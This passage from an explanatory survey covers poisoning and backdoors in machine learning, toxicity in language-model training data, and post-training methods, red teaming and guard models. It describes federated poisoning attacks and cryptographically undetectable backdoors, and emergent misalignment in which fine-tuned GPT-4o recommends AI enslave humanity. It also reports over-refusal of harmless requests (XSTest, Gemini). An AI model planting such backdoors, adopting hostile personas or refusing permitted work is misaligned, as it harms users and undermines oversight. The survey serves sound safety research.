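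In the experiments, which used a model that recognised handwritten digits, the attacker controlled 20 of 100 participants and saw only those 20 participants' data. The share of wrong answers rose from 11 to 75 per cent with Krum, from 6 to 28 per cent with the median and from 6 to 14 per cent with the trimmed mean. Krum probably did worst because it adopts only one participant's update, so if it chooses the attacker's, no honest update dilutes the damage. Fang and colleagues also adapted Reject On Negative Impact, the defence from the spam experiments, so that the server removed updates that made the model worse on test data. Versions of this defence worked well in some cases but not against the attack designed for Krum.

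Shejwalkar and colleagues dispute that an attacker could control such a large share of participants. Gboard had about a billion installations, so controlling 25 per cent of them would require 250 million Android phones. They estimate that an attacker might realistically poison the data on up to 0.1 per cent of the phones in a large system, but manipulate the updates themselves on at most 0.01 per cent, because that requires breaking into each phone's software. A criminal with access to so many phones could make money more easily by stealing passwords.

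They simulated conditions closer to those of a commercial system. A handwriting task had 34,000 participants, of whom the server selected 50 in each of 500 rounds. If an attacker controlled 0.01 per cent of participants, the server would select one of them only two or three times during training. Even ordinary averaging of updates produced a usable model, although the paper is inconsistent about the damage from manipulated updates. Its introduction reports a fall in accuracy from 83.4 to 73.4 per cent, but its detailed results show a loss of about 2 percentage points. A simple defence called norm-bounding, which shrinks any oversized update to a fixed limit, kept the loss below 1 point. Robust averaging did about as well but required more computation.

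This is a strong answer to Fang and colleagues, who found that their own attacks became effective only when more than 10 to 15 per cent of participants were malicious. They had suggested that an attacker could register large numbers of fake devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that a company with millions of fake participants should fix its registration checks before using federated learning. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which has an interest in the answer but knows more than outsiders about what such attacks would cost. Their simulations used public data because the data in real systems are private.

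These reassuring results do not cover backdoors, because Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks that reduce accuracy for everybody. They acknowledge in their appendix that changing labels alone can insert a backdoor despite the best defences. The 8 attackers among 80,000 participants in Bagdasaryan's experiment made up 0.01 per cent, exactly the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. An attacker who wants to plant one answer does not have to outweigh thousands of honest updates on the main task, because most of them have nothing to do with the trigger. *Partner in Crime* (2024) reported a way to strengthen attacks on chosen classes that still worked against Krum and the median.

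The argument about numbers is also weaker for small groups of organisations. If ten hospitals train a model together, each is 10 per cent of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that poisoned patient or customer records had no effect in such a group as long as few of the people supplying them were malicious. They did not test a hospital that manipulates its updates, because they considered it unlikely that a professionally run organisation would break its contract or let an intruder stay in its systems for long. That judgement may well be right, but no experiment supports it.

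### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Each new defence against backdoors had prompted an attack that evaded it, and researchers did not know whether a better detector could eventually stop these attacks. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical method, provided that certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell applicants a service that guarantees approval by changing a few insignificant digits in their applications.

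One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anybody can check. The company adds a signature check to the finished model. If part of an application is a valid signature of the rest, the model approves the loan. Otherwise, the application goes to the original model. A bank that can only submit applications and look at the answers has no practical way to find an application on which the two models differ. Seeing some triggered applications wouldn't help it make another. The company can also build the network so that further training by the usual method leaves the backdoor intact. However, an expert who can read the weights might notice the signature check, because this construction does not hide it.

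Inspecting the weights does not reveal the other construction, but this has been proved only for some simple types of network, in which the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The dishonest company uses the correct data and follows the correct procedure, but it draws the random numbers from a specially prepared source. They look random to anybody without the key, but the key reveals a pattern that can reverse the model's decision. Distinguishing them from ordinary random numbers would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable, so spectral signatures and any other efficient test would fail. Unlike with the signature version, anybody who sees one application before and after the change can work out the key and use it.

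Most modern networks also start from random numbers but then adjust them throughout training. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the hidden pattern could survive this training. Their proof shows that undetectable backdoors exist, but not that every backdoor is undetectable or that anybody has used one. They remark that somebody with the weights could probably detect a backdoor planted by poisoning the data, citing the success of spectral methods.

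In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) later proved a related result on whether an attacker could use poisoned examples to plant a trigger-recognition rule that a defender could not work out. Knowing the rule matters because, if it is complex, the attacker can produce a new trigger each time the defender blocks an old one.

The proof starts with an attacker who poisons a model with 1,000 examples, each labelled according to whether it contains a trigger. If the model then recognises new triggers correctly, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with 1,000 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too complex for any efficient procedure to learn from examples, the attacker's training will also fail. A secret key does not help the attacker, because information about it can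 reach the model only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With an easy secret rule about lists of numbers and 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacked models recognised new cases with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 per cent. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both did no better than chance. The attacked models had memorised most of their training examples but had not learned anything that applied to new ones.

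The two results are compatible because they concern different attackers and different tasks for the defender:

| Proof | How the backdoor gets in | What the defender can examine | What the defender can or cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | A direct change to the finished model | The model's answers | Cannot efficiently tell the altered model from the original |
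| Goldwasser and colleagues, random numbers | Prepared random numbers used in training | The weights and the training data | Cannot efficiently tell whether there is a backdoor |
| Kaneko | The labels of poisoned examples | The weights, and labelled inputs with and without triggers | Can learn the trigger rule from as many examples as the attacker used |

Kaneko's result applies only after someone has collected representative triggers, which is often the hardest part, so it does not guarantee that a defender will discover a backdoor. He tried to collect them with an existing search tool similar in purpose to Neural Cleanse. It worked when the trigger required up to eight phrases to appear together, but with ten phrases most attempts failed within the 10,000 examples allowed. The proof also excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has tailored to the secret rule, so it does not cover every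 kind of correctly labelled poison.

Kaneko's proof offers some reassurance to a company that trains its own model on data from strangers, but not to a bank that buys a finished model from a company it does not trust. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that such a customer demand cryptographic proof that the seller followed the agreed training procedure and that the random numbers were generated honestly. This would be expensive, and it is difficult to arrange when the customer is paying for the seller's expertise and can't specify the procedure. The customer could instead add random noise to each input and average the model's answers, which disrupts triggers that depend on very small changes. More noise stops larger triggers but makes the model less accurate, and a seller who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it.

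## Language models and the toxic text of the web, from 2019

A language model can produce abuse without a backdoor, because ordinary web text contains plenty of abuse. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, was trained on about 8 million documents that Reddit users had linked to. Developers have tried deleting abusive text before training and correcting the model afterwards. Deletion also removes harmless writing by and about minorities, and some researchers now argue that a model trained on very little abuse is harder to correct.

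### From a harmless prompt to an insult

Pretraining teaches a model to predict how a text continues, and that depends on what kind of text it is. The same opening words can appear on an advice page and in a hostile forum, and the model has only the words to go by. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a simplified account in which the prediction is a sum over possible sources:

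P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(next word | text so far, source) × P(source | text so far)

Suppose a prompt begins a complaint about a neighbour, and the model in effect gives it a 95 per cent chance of coming from an advice page and a 5 per cent chance of coming from a hostile forum. If the next word is an insult 0.1 per cent of the time on the advice page and 10 per cent of the time in the forum, the overall probability of an insult is about 0.6 per cent. Text generators usually pick each word at random according to such probabilities, so an insult will occasionally come up. The model then has to continue text that includes the insult, which raises the probability of the forum from 5 to 84 per cent, and more abuse is likely to follow.

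### RealToxicityPrompts

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happened. They took 100,000 sentences from an open imitation of GPT-2's training collection, cut each one in half and used the first half as a prompt. They scored the text with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier that estimates how likely a comment is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic, which made about 22,000 prompts toxic and 77,000 non-toxic. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation.

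| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 90 | 60 |
| GPT-2 | 88 | 48 |
| GPT-3 | 87 | 50 |
| CTRL, in web style | 85 | 50 |
| CTRL, in Wikipedia style | 82 | 44 |

The last column shows the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, not the share of all continuations that were toxic. GPT-2 would reach 48 per cent with an average rate of only about 2.6 per cent per attempt, or somewhat more if a few prompts produced most of the toxic text. That is still a lot for a product with many users. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a later Google model, warns that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be very problematic for applications.

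The prompts were also harder than everyday text. Because abuse is fairly rare online, Gehman and colleagues drew equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and in most toxic sentences only one half was toxic. As a result, more than a third of the "non-toxic" prompts were openings of sentences that scored as toxic when complete. Even without a prompt, every model could be expected to produce at least one toxic text in 100.

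Perspective was less reliable on machine-written text. Its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the researchers' own judgements for 100 web documents, but only 0.65 for 100 texts by GPT-2.

The researchers then scored the training data for toxicity. They found that 4.3 per cent of documents in GPT-2's collection were toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit forums. At least 63,000 documents had also appeared as links in forums that Reddit later banned or put behind a warning. The best evidence that such text causes abuse comes from an experiment in which Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents. Training on toxic documents raised the share of non-toxic prompts that led to abuse from 48 to 77 per cent, while training on non-toxic documents lowered it to 23 per cent.

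### Audits that changed the data

Image collections had similar problems. In 2020 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images after the researchers Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu reported racist and misogynistic slurs among its labels. The team behind ImageNet, a collection central to modern image recognition, removed offensive labels from its "person" category. Both collections took their labels from WordNet, a database of English words that includes slurs, so offensive labels could enter without a malicious contributor.

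A more serious discovery concerned LAION-5B, a public index of billions of image links and captions that developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* announced that the index included known images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected instances, 1,008 of which outside organisations had confirmed. Fewer than one entry in a million was a suspected instance, so anybody checking a random sample would almost certainly have found nothing. Fortune (2023) reported that researchers had previously thought image generators produced abuse images by combining adult pornography with innocent photographs of children.

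LAION, the non-profit that made the index, took it down. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, it released a cleaned version eight months later, after working with Stanford and with anti-abuse organisations in Canada and the United Kingdom. The Decoder reports that LAION compared the index with partners' lists of known material and removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead already. About 5.5 billion image and caption pairs remain. People with old copies can use the new release to find and delete the same entries. The correction does not affect models trained on the old index, or any generator that can combine adult pornography with innocent photographs.

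Audits of text can also have consequences, as a much smaller case shows. BabyLM is a research competition for models trained on at most 100 million words. An analysis found that its supposedly child-friendly text was more toxic than the training data of some larger models, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced a detoxified replacement.

### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, built its chatbot Lee Luda from private messages instead of web pages and gave it the persona of a 20-year-old student. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reports that it attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. In early January 2021, users complained that it made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* reports that the company apologized and decided to suspend the service. Scatter Lab said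 it had come across discriminatory terms and hateful expressions during testing, so it knew of the risk before launch.

Microsoft never disclosed what Tay had learned from, but Lee Luda's training data became public knowledge because a regulator investigated. Lee (2021), in *South Korean AI chatbot developer fined for illegally collecting personal data*, reports that Scatter Lab had used 9.4 billion mobile chats from some 600,000 users of its other services. According to Verdict, the company had collected data on 200,000 children under 14, and the training data later appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub with names in it.

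The abusive remarks prompted the investigation, but the regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $93,000) for misusing personal data in breach of privacy law. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) breaks the total into a surcharge of 55.5 million won and an administrative fine of 47.8 million. A group of users also sued, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists a June 2025 judgment as under appeal.

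The messages are a plausible source of the abuse, since people say things to friends and partners that they would not post in public. The privacy findings don't show which messages, if any, led to Lee Luda's insults, or how much users provoked them. But a company that had asked for consent might have looked more closely at what it was collecting.

### The first remedies

Gehman and colleagues compared several ways of making GPT-2 less abusive. The results are again the percentage of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation:

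| Method | How it works | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 88 | 48 |
| Word blocklist | Gives every listed word a probability of zero | 81 | 43 |
| Toxicity labels | Trains further on labelled documents, then requests the non-toxic kind | 84 | 44 |
| Vocabulary shifting | Raises the scores of words associated with non-toxic text | 80 | 39 |
| Clean text | Trains further on non-toxic documents only | 59 | 23 |
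| PPLM | Uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity as it writes | 49 | 17 |

The blocklist achieved little because people can be abusive without using any listed word. Further training on clean text worked much better, but it requires access to the weights and enough computing power to change them.

PPLM looks best, but it had fewer chances to produce toxic text. Each continuation took 14 seconds instead of 0.2, so the researchers gave it only 10 attempts per prompt, while the other methods had 25. With 25 attempts, its result for non-toxic prompts could have been as high as 37 per cent, which would be worse than further training on clean text. The 14-second delay would also be too long for most chatbot users.

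Later methods still leave many toxic answers. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an already post-trained open model, on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups. The paper's new training method cut the share of toxic answers from 39.5 to 20.0 per cent, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 1.85 to 4.44.

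### Whose writing the filters remove

Nearly all these remedies depend on a toxicity classifier or a list of bad words, and both make more mistakes about some people than others. Gehman and colleagues note that classifiers rely too much on particular words and can overestimate the toxicity of harmless sentences such as "I'm a gay man". Sap and colleagues (2019) found a similar bias against African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. People who label training examples may mistake a friendly expression in the dialect for an insult, and a classifier trained on their labels will learn the same mistake.

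If a developer then uses that classifier to filter offensive text out of web data, its labeling errors make the training data more discriminatory, because the filter removes too many documents in the dialect. The language model then has fewer examples from which to learn the dialect. Gehman and colleagues warned that this could make models perform worse for users who are not White, and two 2021 papers, one by Xu and colleagues and one by Welbl and colleagues, reported that detoxification had reduced quality for minority dialects.

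Dodge and colleagues (2021) studied a related problem with blocklists in C4, a widely used web collection whose makers had deleted pages containing words on a list of mainly sexual terms. As Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) summarise the finding in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, such lists suppress non-pornographic writing by gay and transgender people, sex educators and sex workers, as well as innocent mentions of body parts and identities.

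Stranisci and colleagues tested C4's blocklist and three other pretraining filters on recent web pages. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, the blocklist caught 76.8 per cent of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people. It caught 61.4 per cent of those mentioning women, compared with 47.3 per cent of those mentioning men. These percentages exclude sentences that passed every filter, so they greatly overstate how much of the writing about any group the blocklist would remove. Three guard models showed the same differences.

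Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the usual share of mistakes may be lower. The filters also missed many toxic or demeaning sentences. One guard model flagged 2,948 that had passed all four filters.

A better classifier would distinguish abuse from writing about abuse. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes one trained on 253,000 web pages. It sorts text into safe, toxic and "topical", a category for pages that discuss a harmful subject without being harmful. Most of the pages it wrongly labelled toxic were reports about harm, so even a classifier designed to make this distinction still makes mistakes with it.

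### Training on toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues argued that a model needs a clear internal representation of toxicity before anyone can suppress it precisely. This challenged the long-accepted case for filtering toxic text out of training data, which was that a model can't easily imitate what it has never read.

A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions to put them in, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues define how entangled a concept is by its largest overlap with any other:

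entanglement of concept *i* = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all other concepts *j*

Here *v*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, with length 1. The measure is 0 if the concept has a direction to itself and 1 if it shares one completely. If toxicity largely shares a direction with, say, informal speech, suppressing toxicity will damage informal speech too. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, rare concepts were the most entangled, and they became less entangled as the researchers added examples of them.

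The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an open design for a language model with about a billion weights. Li and colleagues trained one version on C4 alone and others on the same text plus increasing amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, until 4chan made up 25 per cent. They trained each version twice. Then they applied several corrections and used Perspective to score the models' continuations of 3,000 ToxiGen prompts from 0 to 100:

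| Correction after pretraining | C4 only | With 10 per cent 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from the direction for toxicity while it writes. Without correction, the 4chan model was more abusive than the clean one, but it was less abusive after every correction. Weak steering barely affected its ability to predict ordinary text, whereas strong steering reduced that ability more than it did in the clean model. When 4chan made up more than 10 per cent of the training data, the benefit from steering shrank.

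The paper says the 4chan model with weak steering outperformed all the alternatives, but this is true only on ToxiGen. On RealToxicityPrompts it scored 20.1, worse than the clean model with strong steering, which scored 13.3. At equal steering strength, the 4chan model did better on both tests.

The experiment is less relevant to ordinary filtering than the paper's title suggests. C4's makers had already filtered it, and Li and colleagues then added concentrated abusive text, which is different from leaving naturally occurring toxic pages in place. They used small models and little training text by commercial standards, and they judged success with Perspective, which has its own biases. The benefit also depends on the steering staying in place. If a developer publishes the weights, anybody can switch off the steering and will then have a more abusive model than if the developer had used clean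 data.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly, but some related results agree with it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion weights and gave them all the same safety training, after which the models refused nearly every harmful request. A little more training on school mathematics then weakened the refusals. The model pretrained on unfiltered text now complied with 38.8 per cent of harmful requests, and one pretrained only on the safest text complied with 43.8 per cent. The difference is small, and keeping only the safest text also narrows the range of subjects a model learns about.

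Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, likewise found that a model pretrained only on safe text was the least safe of four versions before any post-training. But the other three were also trained on rewritten harmful pages and examples of refusals, so the result does not show that raw abuse is useful. The two studies are also not independent, because all five researchers on this one had worked on *Safety Pretraining*. Both measured compliance with harmful requests, which differs from a tendency to insult people.

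Other experiments support removal. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) deleted the 3.39 per cent of sentences in the BabyLM text that were toxic or hateful. This significantly reduced the model's social bias and slightly harmed its performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance by a similar amount but did not reduce bias as much, so the benefit came from removing the toxic text, not just from having less data. The experiment did not test whether the cleaned model was easier or harder to correct later, which is Li and colleagues' main question.

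Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran a similar test on image generators. As the share of unsafe pictures in the training data rose from 0 to 9.6 per cent, the share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6 to 26.4 per cent. Nine tenths of the test prompts were attempts to obtain unsafe images. With ordinary prompts, the rate stayed at about 1 per cent regardless of the training data. The model trained on the cleanest data still produced many unsafe images, probably because it could combine harmless elements into harmful scenes. Filtering clearly reduced nudity and sexual content, but hateful or humiliating imagery did not consistently rise or fall with the amount of unsafe training data.

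Whether filtering works may therefore depend on what a developer wants to prevent. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text about biological threats reliably kept a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, even when somebody later tried to train it back in. The paper suggests that toxicity is different because it is a tendency that doesn't require precise knowledge. A model that knows ordinary English already has most of what it needs to insult somebody, just as an image generator can make a degrading picture out of harmless parts. This difference would explain much of the disagreement about filtering, though the paper offers it only as a hypothesis.

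Developers can also rewrite or label abusive text instead of deleting it or leaving it as it is. Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful pages to explain the harm, which reduced compliance with harmful requests after the mathematics training from 38.8 to 33.6 per cent. Adding examples of refusals and lessons about ethics reduced it to 20.0 per cent. They also marked unsafe passages with a special tag during pretraining. When the model generated text, a search procedure discarded continuations rated as likely to lead to the tag, and compliance fell to about 8 per cent. Rewriting keeps historical facts that a filter would delete, but it can introduce the rewriting model's own faults. This may be why rewriting toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little in the BabyLM experiment.

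Castillo and colleagues go further and give the model a separate channel for descriptions of the text it should write. Words in a prompt cannot alter this channel, so a hostile prompt is less likely to make the model write like a hostile forum. Their largest model has about 3 billion weights, and it resisted attempts to override its controls better than comparable open models. Like tagging, the method has to be part of pretraining.

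Meanwhile, developers continue to filter training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes automatic removal of sexual content and sensitive personal data before pretraining, followed by separate safety training. Making a model easier to correct, even if it might work, does not justify keeping child abuse images or private messages, because using them harms the people concerned whatever the model later produces. For ordinary abusive text, the evidence favours testing the finished system with and without the filter, including on minority dialects, before deleting text on a large scale.

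## Assistants trained to avoid offence and how they still fail, from 2022

Since 2022, developers have relied mainly on post-training to stop chatbots from repeating the abuse in their pretraining text. It has made assistants much more polite, but it can also make them refuse harmless requests. Some of the worst failures since then came from corrections, instructions and product features that the companies had added themselves, and had little to do with abusive web text.

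### Learning from preferences

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote the example answers for it to imitate and ranked alternative answers to the same prompt. From these rankings a second network, the reward model, learned to give every answer a score, which translates into a prediction about people's choices:

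P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model gives a polite reply a score of 2 and a sarcastic one a score of 0, it predicts that people will prefer the polite reply 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores when the contractors' choices differ from these predictions.

In the last stage the assistant trains for high scores, but if it pursued the score alone, it would drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the version trained on example answers:

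quantity to maximise = reward score − β × log(probability of the answer now ÷ its probability before this stage)

If an answer has become ten times as likely, the penalty is about 2.3 × β. This keeps the assistant's answers sensible, but also keeps the assistant fairly close to the earlier model, which was trained on all the abuse.

When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when prompted to be abusive, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. Its training had mostly taught it to follow instructions, which becomes a liability when the instructions are harmful.

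### Written principles

The contractors' rankings reflect unwritten rules about what is offensive. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) describes Anthropic's attempt to write the rules down. It also reports that people who ranked answers for harmlessness tended to reward evasion, so earlier assistants learned to say they couldn't help.

The method starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which will answer almost anything. The researchers give it a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, then ask it to criticise its answer according to one of 16 written principles and rewrite it. After several rounds, they train a model on the rewritten answers. That model produces pairs of answers to new prompts, and a language model chooses the better answer in each pair according to a principle. These choices replace the human rankings for harmlessness, while people still rank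 answers for helpfulness. The rest of the training works as it did for InstructGPT.

People who compared the results found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human rankings alone, and about as helpful. It usually explained its objections instead of avoiding the question. With too much training, it began to lecture users or add stock phrases of reassurance. A written list is easier to criticise than thousands of rankings. But a model has to apply the list to each case, and a phrase such as "avoid offensive content" leaves most of the hard decisions to that model.

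### Red teaming and guard models

Developers look for remaining faults by red teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke bad answers before the public does. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues published 38,961 attacks written by paid participants with their paper *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They found that assistants trained on human preferences became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other models they tested did not.

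Because human testers are slow and expensive, Perez, Huang and colleagues used a language model to write half a million questions for a DeepMind chatbot (*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, 2022). A classifier judged more than 18,000 of the replies, or 3.7 per cent, offensive. The method finds only what the classifier recognises, and toxicity classifiers misjudge some groups' writing. A low rate is also a poor measure of the risk from a determined user, who can try thousands of variations and needs only one to work.

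A guard model adds a second defence that does not depend on the assistant's own training. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) described one from Meta with 7 billion weights. It takes a list of forbidden categories along with the conversation and labels the user's message or the assistant's answer as safe or unsafe. An operator can therefore change the list without retraining the guard, so a school and a crime-fiction site can use different lists.

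Guard models can be very effective when it is clear what to block. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested guards on 10,000 machine-written attempts to extract dangerous information, chiefly about chemical weapons. The guards reduced the share that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and each answer took 23.7 per cent more computation. Similar results would be harder to get for insults, because people agree much less about what to block.

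### Refusing harmless requests

An assistant that refused everything would never offend anybody, so a rate of harmful answers means little without the rate of wrongful refusals. *XSTest* (2023), by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 per cent of them with its standard system prompt and 14 per cent without it. The system prompt therefore caused more of the refusals than the model's weights did, and an operator could easily have removed it. Llama 2 is now long out of date, so these figures do not describe current assistants.

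*OR-Bench* (2024), a much larger test, found that models which refused more toxic requests generally refused more harmless ones too. These mistaken refusals affect some people more than others. Someone asking about a slur that a colleague used against her needs the same words as someone who wants to use the slur, so an assistant that refuses requests because of their wording will refuse to help her.

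### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and got images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for America's founding fathers produced similar results. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

The fault began with a reasonable attempt to correct bias. Image generators trained on web pictures tend to show doctors as White men and cleaners as women, a problem OpenAI had faced with DALL·E 2 in 2022. OpenAI's remedy applied only when a prompt, such as "a firefighter", described a person without specifying race or sex. However, a prompt about a particular time and place may imply a good deal about a person's race and sex without specifying them.

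In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive responsible for the feature, wrote that the company had tuned it to show a range of people but had failed to allow for cases where a range was clearly wrong. He added that the model had become much more cautious than intended and refused some innocent requests. He did not say how much of the tuning was done in training and how much through instructions added to users' prompts.

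Google applied the correction too broadly. A developer may want varied pictures of firefighters but not of the Wehrmacht, and a rule that ignores context applies to both. Testing a few dozen historical prompts before launch would probably have exposed the problem. Google had evidently tested whether the correction worked where it was needed, but not whether it also changed images where it wasn't.

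### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public on his social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and restricted the account.

xAI apologised four days later. It attributed the posts to a change in the code that feeds the chatbot, which it described as independent of the underlying language model. For 16 hours, the change had brought outdated instructions back into use. They told Grok to be unafraid of offending people who were politically correct, and to match the tone and context of the post it was answering. When the post was extremist, Grok matched that too. xAI said it had found the responsible lines by experiment, but it did not publish the results.

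Musk first said that Grok had been too eager to please its users. He later wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix its behaviour through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He promised to choose the training data for a later model more carefully.

The timing supports xAI's account, since the behaviour appeared with the instructions and largely stopped when the company removed them. But an instruction to match the tone of a post contains no antisemitism. Grok had presumably learned that from the web, as GPT-2 had learned abuse. Both explanations can be true, because the instructions seem to have triggered the behaviour that day, while the weights determined what Grok said. Finding out how much each contributed would require giving the same instructions and posts to several other models and counting the antisemitic answers. If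 the others produced few, Grok's training would be the larger part of the problem.

Tay may have learned from its users, but Grok did not need to learn anything from the posts that provoked it, because they were part of its input. According to IT-Online, the European Commission sent X questions about Grok on 19 September 2025, some of them about the antisemitic content.

### Hostility learned from bad code

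Training can also make a model produce hostile output when the training data contains no hostility. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered this by accident and described it in *Emergent Misalignment*, a version of which later appeared in *Nature*. They trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples that contained no insults or politics. In each example, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it.

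The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight of these questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were what they call misaligned. The model recommended that AI enslave humanity, gave dangerous advice, and chose leading Nazis as dinner party guests. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1 and about 5 per cent with a smaller open model. The eight questions were chosen because they brought out the effect, so these rates are not estimates of how often an ordinary user would see it.

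In a control experiment, the user in the training examples said that the insecure code was for a computer security class, and training on the same code then produced almost no hostile answers. The original model seems to have learned to behave in general like the kind of assistant that would secretly give a customer bad code. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that turned hostile only when a trigger was present. Like other backdoored models, it passed almost every test without the trigger.

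Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, got misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent without using code, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. A company that trains an assistant on its customer-service records, some of which are wrong, could conceivably cause mild misalignment by accident.

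In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model, using a method that breaks its internal activity into thousands of separate patterns, or features. They compared the features before and after the harmful training. One that had become much more active also responded strongly to the words of morally dubious characters in ordinary text, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made a model without the harmful training give hostile answers, and weakening it made the harmfully trained model behave better, so the feature helps cause the misaligned behaviour.

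Surprisingly, thirty further training steps on 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce one damaged model's rate of misaligned answers to zero. This is encouraging for a developer who notices the problem, but less so if the model may also have a backdoor, which the test questions would miss.

No public evidence suggests that such training caused Grok's posts in July 2025. But the experiments help explain how a few lines of instructions could have such a large effect. Pretraining on web text exposes a model to many hostile characters, and post-training leaves it able to imitate them when prompted.

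### Grok's images of real people

Grok's next scandal was over sexualized images, and it required neither a hostile model nor a forgotten instruction. xAI had advertised a "spicy mode" for sexual content, and according to Virginia's lawsuit it gave all users tools to generate and edit images in December 2025. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports the lawsuit's allegation that the company had removed industry-standard safeguards. Anybody on X could reply to a woman's photograph, ask Grok to undress her, and have the result posted publicly.

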